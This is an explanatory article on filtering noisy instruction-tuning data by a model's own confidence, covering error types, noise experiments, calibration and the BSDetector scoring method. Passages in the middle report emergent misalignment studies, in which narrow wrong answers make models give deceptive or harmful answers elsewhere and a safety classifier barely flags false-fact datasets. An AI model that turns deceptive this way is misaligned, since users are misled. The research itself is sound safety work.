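# Filtering noisy instruction-tuning data by the model's own confidence

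## What is noisy instruction-tuning data, and how much harm does it do?

Instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning, is the stage of training at which a language model learns to answer requests. A developer starts with a base model, which is the model before this stage, and trains it on pairs of prompts and target responses that it should learn to produce. The datasets range from a few thousand pairs to well over a hundred thousand, and people rarely read every pair. Some pairs are noise because the target response is wrong, belongs to a different prompt, or has the wrong format.

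A developer can use the base model itself to clean noisy data. The developer samples the model's own answers to each prompt, checks whether they agree with the target response, prompts the model to rate its confidence that the target is correct, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. The developer then discards low-scoring pairs or replaces their responses. How much this helps depends on which errors the data contain and how much harm each kind does.

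Two pairs from an English–French dataset show what the training does. In the good pair, the prompt asks for a translation of "Swimming at night is dangerous" and the target is "Il est dangereux de nager de nuit", which is correct. In the bad pair the prompt is the same and the target is "C'est la saison des fraises": it is strawberry season. Training treats the two alike. It adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

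$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target. Each token of the target becomes a little more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If anything the strawberries get more attention, because a response that the model found improbable produces a larger loss and so a stronger correction.

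### Where the errors come from

Wrong answers come mainly from annotation errors by people and hallucinations by models, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact (Luo, Luo and colleagues, *RobustFT*, 2024). Hallucinations matter more as models write more of the data. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early project, a model wrote instructions, inputs and outputs for its own training. One author checked 200 examples and judged every field valid in only 54% of them. *DoG-Instruct* (2023) compared several datasets by hand, using a search engine to check the facts in 50 examples from each. Datasets that a model had written from scratch contained more factual errors than those built around human documents, but the latter read less fluently because they kept some of the noise of real text.

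Mismatched pairs join a sound prompt to a sound response that answers something else. *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) attributes them to mistakes in data processing. For example, a script that shifts one column by a row can mismatch every pair in the file, even though each response may be flawless on its own.

Malformed responses contain the right content but in the wrong format or mixed with unneeded text. *TransClean* (2026) collected translations from 12 language models across 22 language pairs and found that some included unrequested explanations and others were in the wrong language. A model trained on translations with added explanations learns to add them too.

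Flawed prompts are vague, incomplete or impossible to fulfil. The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which documents repairs to a popular model-written dataset, describes prompts that ask for a summary of an article but supply only its web address. The model that wrote the responses could not open the address, so it summarised an invented article. Here a flawed prompt led to a wrong target response, and the categories often overlap in this way.

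### Errors in the target and errors in the prompt

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), also the source of the strawberry example, compares these kinds of noise most directly. The researchers fine-tuned three small or older models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion), on each of three tasks: judging whether a Yelp review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. Training sets held 10,000 or 20,000 examples, and the researchers corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of them.

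They corrupted the training data in three ways. For wrong targets, they flipped the review's label, swapped the answer for a random one from the training pool, or replaced the translation with an unrelated sentence, depending on the task. For typing errors, they altered a character in about 10% of the input's words. For grammar errors, they changed about 15% of the input's words by rule, such as turning "is" into "are" or "an" into "a". They then tested every model on the same clean data. The scores below are accuracy for reviews, F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) for questions, and BLEU (phrase overlap with a reference translation) for translation, all out of 100.

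| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong targets | 30% wrong targets | 40% wrong targets | 40% typing errors | 40% grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
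| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong targets lowered the score in 26 of the 27 cases. Errors in the input never lowered it by more than about two points at any error rate, and they often coincided with a small gain.

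The individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30% wrong labels than with none, and on questions it fell to 52.2 at 30% and climbed back to 73.9 at 40%. GPT-2's rise from 35.5 to 44.0 on questions with misspelled passages also looks like chance, since the same model scored 34.9 at the 30% rate. Random variation between training runs explains a good part of this. When the researchers retrained Llama-2 three more times on reviews with 40% flipped labels, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the examples, its accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. So at this rate the same data can leave a model unharmed or ruin it (27.2% is well below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way task), and a single run is weak evidence of how accuracy changes with the amount of noise.

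Flipping 40% of the labels is severe when there are only two options, because flipping 50% would leave the labels with no information. Random wrong translations share no pattern, so the correct translation is the only consistent signal. This may be why the two larger models' translation performance barely dropped.

The comparison is also uneven, because a corrupted target is entirely wrong while a corrupted input keeps about nine in ten of its words. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged prompts much more heavily. They took 122,806 pairs from three instruction datasets and altered the instruction in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them, leaving the responses and any accompanying text unchanged. They used six methods: removing function words such as "the" and "of", or shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words.

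Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after tuning on the intact set, and 66.0% after tuning on the set with every instruction damaged. The same model also scored 65.8% with no tuning. Since clean tuning did not change its score, MMLU is unlikely to show much of the harm from damaged instructions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gives better evidence, because clean tuning raised its score from 75.8% to 78.1%, and tuning on only damaged instructions raised it to 78.6%. In a separate run, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words of every instruction, and the 8B model did about as well on school mathematics problems as after clean tuning (58.0% against 56.0%, with a spread of about two points between runs). They suggest that the model works out the task from the accompanying text. During training it also has the correct response to learn from.

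The evidence is mixed. An appendix to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) reports a more noticeable loss when noise was added to the source side of the translation pairs. In translation, the source sentence is most of the content, so damaging it can break the link between prompt and target, which a misspelled instruction does not do.

### How much wrong data a model tolerates

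Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-style questions with 30, 50 and 70% noise, as a baseline for their repair method. The untuned model scored 65.3%. After plain fine-tuning, it scored 59.5%, 47.5% and 37.3%, respectively. They describe the first drop as 8.9%, which is a relative figure; the absolute drop is 5.8 points. At 70% noise, the model had lost most of its lead over random guessing, which would score about 25% with four options.

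Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, looked for a threshold for how much of the training data can be wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, on 6,000 examples each from coding, finance, health and law, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the answers wrong. A second language model graded the results on 100 new questions per domain. In coding, the share of answers graded poor or dangerous was 49% with 90% wrong data, and fell to 29, 10, 5 and 3% as the wrong share fell to 75, 50, 25 and 10%. In finance, health and law, this share fell more steeply when the errors were obvious, from 41–57% with 75% wrong data to 8–10% with 50% wrong data. They concluded that at least half the data must be correct.

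The effect of low noise rates is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in the abstract that 10 to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance, but in the results they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant. Their counts of outright failures favour the second statement. The untuned GPT-4o failed 4 coding questions in 100, and the model tuned on 10% incorrect data failed 3. But the tuned model earned far fewer top grades in finance, with 16 answers graded "excellent" compared with 89 for the untuned model. Nearly all of the tuned model's other answers were graded "good".

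Noise may not be the cause of that drop. The study has no model tuned on wholly correct data; its graphs show the untuned model at the 100% mark. Perhaps the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own, and the model learned to write like them. The MMLU row from Luo and colleagues also lacks a model tuned on wholly correct data. Both studies show well how performance worsens as noise increases, but neither can distinguish the harm done by the first few per cent of noise from the harm done by fine-tuning itself. That is unfortunate, because datasets with a few per cent of errors are much more common than datasets with 70%.

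Some of the harm does not appear in task scores. In emergent misalignment, training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000 and found mild misalignment once 25% of health answers, or 75% of code answers, were bad. A feature inside the model associated with toxic characters in text was already more active when 5% of the answers were bad.

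Wrong answers can do harm even when their content is innocuous. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but innocuous answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong, while general capability hardly changed. The effect was strongest for answers to which the model had assigned low probability before training, which a confidence score should rank lowest. In a companion experiment with false news facts, a standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset. However, these datasets consisted entirely of false answers, so the result does not transfer directly to a normal dataset with a few errors.

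### When a wrong answer still teaches something

Long worked solutions are the main exception to the rule that wrong targets harm training. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 48,000 solutions to mathematics problems, sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, and trained other models on each half. Models trained on only the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones. A solution with an error in one line still shows how to break a problem into steps, which was apparently most of what the models had to learn. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar result. Altered digits and wrong final answers did little harm, while inserted, deleted or shuffled steps did a lot.

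The tolerance has limits. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a model write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into correct ones. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18, 14, 12 and 8% when 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the training solutions were flawed. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires reaching an exact target number, the same model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on incorrect ones.

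Solutions with correct final answers can also be bad training data. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on solutions that a model had written with and without seeing the answer. Showing the model the answer first lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 16.2 points, mostly because of solutions that gave the result early and then justified it. A filter that checks only final answers does not remove these solutions.

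A filter should therefore mainly check whether the substance of the target response is right for its prompt. Discarding pairs because the prompt has spelling mistakes removes data that does little harm. A vague or impossible prompt does harm mostly by leading to a bad response, which a check on the target can still catch. It is less clear how much harm malformed responses do, since the experiments above hardly test them, but they are part of the target, so the model will learn to imitate them.

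### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

To find wrong targets, the filter gives each pair a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to rise with the probability that the response is good. The score can succeed or fail in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between the score and the actual frequency of being right. Among all responses that score 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the responses into bins by score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

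$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_s - \text{conf}_s \rvert,$$

where $n_s$ is the number of responses in bin $s$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_s$ and $\text{conf}_s$ are the share of correct responses and the average score in that bin. Zero is perfect.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

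Suppose three correct responses score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92, and three wrong ones score 0.94, 0.91 and 0.90. The correct response scores higher in eight of the nine possible correct-wrong pairs, all except 0.92 against 0.94, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, which is good. But the calibration is very poor, because the average score is 0.93 and only half the responses are right. A filter that removes everything below 0.5 would remove nothing, while one that removes the lower-scoring half would catch two of the three wrong responses and lose one correct one.

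Scores can also be too low. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a case in which the ranking is perfect but no score exceeds 0.001. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes the reverse failure, in which a model is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. That model is almost perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for picking out errors. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer with some checked examples can rescale the scores to calibrate them, but any rescaling that keeps their order leaves AUROC unchanged and so cannot improve a bad ranking.

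The confidence filter uses two signals that both tend to be poorly calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the confidence a model states in words is often inaccurate, and that agreement among sampled answers is a coarse measure. With five samples, the share that agrees can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Poor calibration hardly matters for a filter that drops a fixed share of the data, because the filter uses only the ranking. It does matter if the developer sets an absolute cut-off or wants to know how many errors remain.

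AUROC also does not depend on how common errors are. Suppose a filter that applies a cut-off to a score removes 80% of wrong pairs and 20% of right ones. If half of 1,000 pairs are wrong, it removes 400 wrong pairs and 100 right ones. If only 50 are wrong, it removes 40 wrong pairs and 190 right ones, with the same AUROC.

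## How does a model estimate whether a given response is good?

The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to the target response, which is the quantity inside the training loss. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) explains why this score works badly. Many sentences share one meaning, and the model has to divide its probability among them, so "Paris is France's capital" can get a low score merely because "France's capital is Paris" was about as likely. Longer responses also tend to score lower, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect, although Kuhn and colleagues see little theoretical justification for it.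 The score is also unavailable for some commercial models, which return only text and no probabilities.

The first filtering experiments used a scorer called BSDetector, which needs only text. Chen and Mueller designed it to flag bad answers from chatbots (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, 2023) and later applied it to training data. BSDetector combines two signals. Observed consistency, $O$, measures how closely the model's sampled answers agree with the response. Self-reflection certainty, $S$, is the model's answer when asked whether the response is correct. Scoring one instruction-response pair takes seven model calls, five for $O$ and two for $S$.

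### Observed consistency

The model first answers the prompt five times at temperature 1. Temperature controls randomness: at 1 the model draws each token according to its probability, whereas at 0 it picks the most probable token at every step, so its answer hardly varies. If the model has learned the answer, it should keep producing it despite the randomness, and otherwise its answers should differ. MIT Technology Review's *Chatbot answers are all made up* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT correctly answered that "enter" contains one letter n, then changed its answer to two after the question was repeated a few times.

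Raising the temperature too far turns the text to nonsense, so Chen and Mueller also changed the prompt to get more varied responses. Their template asks for a step-by-step explanation followed by an answer, which lets the model reason differently each time. They also tried inserting made-up context and telling the model to answer as a particular persona, but the step-by-step template worked best. Without it, AUROC fell by between 0.03 and 0.11 on their four question sets. Doubling the number of samples to ten helped much less, raising AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 on three of the sets and making almost no difference on the fourth, so they stayed with five.

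Next, a second and much smaller model compares each sampled answer with the response being scored. This model performs natural language inference (NLI), which means classifying two texts as entailing, contradicting or neutral to each other. "The bridge opened in 1932" contradicts "The bridge opened in 1958" and is neutral to "The bridge is made of steel". NLI models can give different results depending on which text comes first, so BSDetector runs the comparison in both orders. If $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the two probabilities of contradiction for sampled answer $y_i$ and response $y$, the similarity is

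$$s_i = 1 - \frac{p_i + p'_i}{2}.$$

Only contradiction lowers this number, so a neutral result counts as agreement. That is sensible when a sampled answer just contains more or less detail than the response, but riskier for mismatched pairs. For example, the sentence about strawberry season does not strictly contradict the correct translation about swimming at night. If the NLI model labels the two neutral, $s_i$ will be high, and the consistency signal will miss an obvious translation error.

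NLI models are also unreliable on one-word answers, which are rare in the data that people train them on. BSDetector therefore adds an exact-match term, $r_i$, which is 1 if the sampled answer and the response are identical and 0 otherwise. The two terms combine as

$$o_i = 0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i, \qquad O = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} o_i.$$

Chen and Mueller set the NLI model's weight to 0.8 by hand and recommend a higher weight for a more trusted NLI model. The best way to compare responses depends on the task. On trivia questions, their combined measure reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.650 for counting shared words. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, counting shared words did better, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.769 for the combined measure.

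### Self-reflection certainty

For the second signal, the model reads the prompt and the response, then answers two follow-up questions. One asks whether the proposed answer is correct, and the model chooses correct, incorrect, or not sure. The other asks whether the model is "really sure" the answer is correct, and the model then chooses again. Both ask for an explanation before the choice, so the model can work through the problem first.

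"Correct" scores 1, "not sure" 0.5 and "incorrect" 0, and $S$ is the average over the two questions, so it can take five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The "really sure" question might catch a hasty verdict, but it might also lead a compliant model to reverse a sound verdict, so that a correct response that should score 1 would score 0.5.

Chen and Mueller first tried asking for a confidence from 0 to 100, but the models almost always gave numbers above 90. Such similar scores do little to separate good responses from bad ones, whereas a three-way choice makes the model accept, reject or abstain. The problem may depend on the model and the task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested the 0-to-100 question on the newer GPT-4o-mini. This method matched the best training-free method on trivia but came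 last of 12 on school mathematics.

### The combined score

The final confidence score is a weighted average of the two signals:

$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S.$$

Suppose a prompt asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (1932). Four of the model's five sampled answers are "It opened in 1932" and one is "It opened in 1923". Suppose also that the NLI comparison gives $s = 0.95$ when two answers agree and $s = 0.1$ when they conflict.

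If the dataset contains the wrong target, "It opened in 1923", one sample supports it and four contradict it. Then

$$O = 0.8 \times \frac{0.95 + 4 \times 0.1}{5} + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.216 + 0.04 = 0.256.$$

If the model answers "incorrect" to one follow-up question and "not sure" to the other, then $S = 0.25$, and the score is $C = 0.7 \times 0.256 + 0.3 \times 0.25 \approx 0.25$.

If the dataset contains the right target, "It opened in 1932", four samples support it and one contradicts it:

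$$O = 0.8 \times \frac{4 \times 0.95 + 0.1}{5} + 0.2 \times \frac{4}{5} = 0.624 + 0.16 = 0.784.$$

Two answers of "correct" give $S = 1$ and $C = 0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 1 \approx 0.85$. Both targets use the same five samples, which saves computation when a dataset has several responses to one prompt.

The score $C$ changes in fairly large steps. One sample switching from full disagreement to full agreement raises it by 0.14, and one follow-up answer switching from "incorrect" to "correct" raises it by 0.15. Repeating the procedure on the same pair could easily change the score by that much.

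Chen and Mueller write that the 0.7 weight should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-reflection, but their formula applies it to observed consistency. Either the explanation or the formula therefore has the weights reversed. Kang and colleagues restate the formula as printed. The table shows how much the choice of weighting matters in the two bridge examples and in two cases where the signals disagree.

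| Case | $O$ | $S$ | $C$ as printed | $C$ with weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, one sample of five supports it | 0.256 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right target, four samples of five support it | 0.784 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Wrong target, all samples repeat it, model rejects it on reflection | 0.96 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Right target, all samples contradict it, model accepts it on reflection | 0.08 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

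The weights matter mainly when the signals disagree. In the two cases where they do, a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 makes opposite decisions under the two versions, and the printed version is wrong both times. The swapped weights aren't necessarily better, because it is just as easy to construct cases in which reflection is the signal that fails. A developer who has some labelled examples can use them to choose the weights. *UQLM* (2025), which presents an open-source Python package for scoring model answers, uses Chen and Mueller's components by default and lets users set the weights themselves or tune them.

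### Scoring a response from a dataset

In BSDetector's original use, the model scores its own answer, generated at temperature 0. CLEAR, the filtering pipeline in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, instead scores the target response from the dataset. The calculation stays the same, and the target response goes in the slot that the follow-up questions already had for a user's answer. But the consistency signal now measures how well the model's sampled answers agree with the target response, rather than with the model's own answer.

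When a model scores its own answer, that answer and the five samples all come from the model, so $O$ is low only if the model's answers vary. A target response comes from somewhere else, so $O$ can be low for two different reasons. One is that the model has a settled answer that conflicts with the target. If all five samples had been "It opened in 1932", the target "It opened in 1923" would have had $O = 0.08$. The other is that the model is guessing. If the five samples had named five different years, none of them 1923, $O$ would again have been 0.08. When the model is guessing, its disagreement is hardly evidence against the target, because a correct target about an obscure fact would get the same score.

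Comparing the samples with one another would separate these cases, but BSDetector compares each sample only with the response being scored. Self-reflection helps somewhat, because a model that can't answer the question can choose "not sure", which gives the pair 0.5. At a weight of 0.3, that adds 0.15 to the final score.

Wording also matters more, because the samples are in the base model's style and the target is in the dataset's. If the right target were just "1932", none of the samples would match it exactly, and its score would fall from 0.85 to 0.74 even if the NLI comparison still worked perfectly. A long target will almost never match a sample word for word, and without an exact match its score cannot exceed $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86$, while a short target can reach 1. In a dataset with both, long targets are therefore at a small disadvantage unrelated to their quality.

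*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* reports scores of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.89 for pairs that the pipeline kept. If the weights were the ones above, at least one sampled answer for each pair must have matched the target exactly. One discarded pair scored 0.03. For a score that low, the model must have rejected the target in its answers to both follow-up questions, and the NLI model must have found a near-certain contradiction in almost every comparison.

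Responses may be easier for a model to judge when it didn't write them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters to judge sampled answers. Models of every size classified answers from smaller models more easily than answers from larger ones. The researchers suggest that a model's own samples lie close to the boundary of what it would classify as valid, or that the model is simply overconfident about them. A target response written by a person has no such connection to the model judging it. But many instruction datasets are written by models, and if the base model or a closely related one wrote the target, the judge may well make the same mistakes.

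CLEAR computes the score with the base model, before any training on the dataset. This order matters because a model already trained on the pair about 1923 would be more likely to sample that answer and to rate it as correct.

The usual alternative is direct scoring, in which a model rates each pair on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. In an example from the same paper, GPT-3.5 gave a 4 to both the correct response and an incorrect response to the same prompt, while BSDetector scored the correct one high and the incorrect one low. The direct-scoring prompt covers completeness, tone and organisation as well as content, so a fluent wrong answer can score well.

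### Why two signals

Sampling several responses reveals an error only when the responses disagree, so it misses an error that the model makes every time. Chen and Mueller give the example of a model that keeps producing the same nonsensical answer to a question it isn't equipped to handle. The Decoder's *Researchers develop method to better detect LLM bullshit* reports that University of Oxford researchers similarly distinguish arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, from systematic ones.

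Self-reflection can sometimes catch a systematic error, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models improved faster at judging answers than at generating them. With the printed weights, however, reflection can lower a score by at most 0.3. In the third row of the table above, a wrong target that the model repeats every time still scores 0.67 after the model rejects it twice.

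In self-reflection, the model is shown the target before rating it, so it may accept "17 × 24 = 418" because the figure looks plausible. Sampling avoids this problem because the model generates its answers without seeing the target. If the sampled answers all come to 408, $O$ will be low regardless of the self-reflection result.

For prompts with many good answers, the estimate has to rely on self-reflection because the consistency signal is mostly noise. If a prompt asks for a recommendation of one novel, the model may name five novels that differ from the target, and the NLI model may classify each as a contradiction. The target is still a good response, and the model can rate it as such when given it to evaluate.

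Both signals come from the same model, so neither corrects an error that the model makes consistently. If the target repeats a popular misconception, all the samples may agree with it and the model may then confirm it, which gives a score of about 0.97. Kang and colleagues warn that self-checking can inherit a model's biases. One remedy is to use an outside judge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes work in which a panel of smaller models judged responses better than one large model did, with less of the bias that comes from relying on a single model. However, an outside judge would remove one advantage of the filter, which is that it needs only the model being trained and a small NLI model.

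### Where the signals came from

Observed consistency descends from self-consistency, a method for improving answers to reasoning problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer,

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$, $m$ is the number of samples, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. On a set of school mathematics problems, this vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

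Wang and colleagues also noticed that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated with accuracy, so it could be used to measure uncertainty. The probabilities that the model assigned to its solutions were much less useful because they were similar for right and wrong solutions. Voting works only when answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues suggested extending it to free text by checking whether two answers agree or contradict each other, which BSDetector does with NLI. BSDetector also keeps the exact-match comparison used in voting, as the term $r_i$.

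Self-reflection certainty is close to what Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "True". BSDetector uses nearly the same question but records which option the model picks, which is coarser but works with any model that returns text. Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. This improved its judgement considerably on questions with short answers and less on longer tasks such as writing code. BSDetector also uses both sampled answers and the model's self-assessment, but it scores them separately and then averages the scores.

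The use of NLI to compare answers by meaning comes from semantic entropy, the method that Kuhn and colleagues introduced. It groups sampled answers that entail each other and then measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x),$$

where $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If the three count as different answers, the entropy is 0.94, which suggests real doubt. If the two Paris answers form one group, it falls to 0.33.

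Kuhn and colleagues' test is stricter than BSDetector's, since two answers count as the same only if each entails the other. They also place the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and so entails nothing. Chen and Mueller describe giving the NLI model only the two answers, which may be part of the reason it struggles with single words. On 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, their NLI check was right 92.7% of the time for trivia and 95.5% for questions about a passage. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared NLI and large language model checks against human groupings, and neither was ahead on every measure.

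Semantic entropy cannot filter prompt-response pairs by itself because it depends only on the prompt. For the same prompt, the targets 1932 and 1923 would get the same value. Kang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a query from uncertainty about a particular answer to it, and a data filter needs to measure the second kind.

People used a model's disagreement with a dataset's labels to find errors before any of these methods existed. *Confident Learning* (2019) applied this idea to classification data, in which every example has one label from a fixed list. The method uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how often each true label appears as each recorded label, then picks out the examples that are probably mislabelled. It found errors in well-known datasets, including the image collections ImageNet and MNIST. Curtis Northcutt, the paper's first author, later worked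 on language-model scoring at Cleanlab, where Chen and Mueller developed BSDetector. MIT Technology Review describes the company's later scorer as the same basic idea applied to chatbots.

Estimating whether a response is good is harder for free text than for classification. A classifier can assign a probability to each of ten labels, but nobody can list every acceptable response to a prompt, so BSDetector has to estimate agreement from a handful of samples. Even in classification, disagreement with a model is an imperfect sign of error. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not closely match those that people recognised.

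### Why the score is not a probability

$C$ is a weighted average of an NLI model's output, a count of exact matches and a set of points for multiple-choice answers. Chen and Mueller fixed the weights by hand, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that a score of 0.85 means an 85% chance that the response is good. The correct target about the bridge scored 0.85 in one wording and 0.74 in another, though both were equally true. Chen and Mueller title their main experiment "Calibration of uncertainty estimates", but they report AUROC there, which depends only on how the scores rank the responses.

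Turning $C$ into a probability takes pairs whose quality somebody has checked. Kang and colleagues describe two standard methods. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve,

$$P(\text{good} \mid C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aC + b)}},$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to match the checked pairs. Isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls as $C$ rises, which is more flexible but needs more checked pairs to be stable.

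The result holds only for data similar to what the developer checked, because the probability that a pair is right also depends on how common errors are. Suppose scores around 0.5 are three times as frequent among wrong pairs as among right ones. In a dataset with 20% noise, the odds that a pair with such a score is right are $\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$, or a probability of 57%. With 2% noise, the odds are $\frac{0.98}{0.02} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 16$, or a probability of 94%.

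## How reliably do these scores tell right answers from wrong ones?

The first evidence dates from 2023, when Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models answered questions from four datasets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school math word problems, CSQA has multiple-choice commonsense questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions with free-text answers. BSDetector scored each answer, and Chen and Mueller measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

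They compared it with three simpler scores. Token likelihood averages the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, which GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide. Sampling alone uses the NLI model to compare sampled answers with the answer being scored, without the step-by-step prompt or the exact-match term. Self-reflection alone uses only the two follow-up questions. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Questions | Model | BSDetector | Self-reflection alone | Sampling alone | Token likelihood |
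|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.867 | 0.521 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.660 | – |
| CSQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.743 | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| CSQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.769 | 0.506 | 0.583 | – |
| SVAMP | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.936 | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.668 |
| SVAMP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.671 | – |
| TriviaQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.828 | 0.653 | 0.769 | 0.708 |
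| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.817 | 0.655 | 0.689 | – |

BSDetector came first in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. Self-reflection was the least dependable of the simpler scores. It was good for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, but close to chance for that model on CSQA and for Text-Davinci-003 on both datasets.

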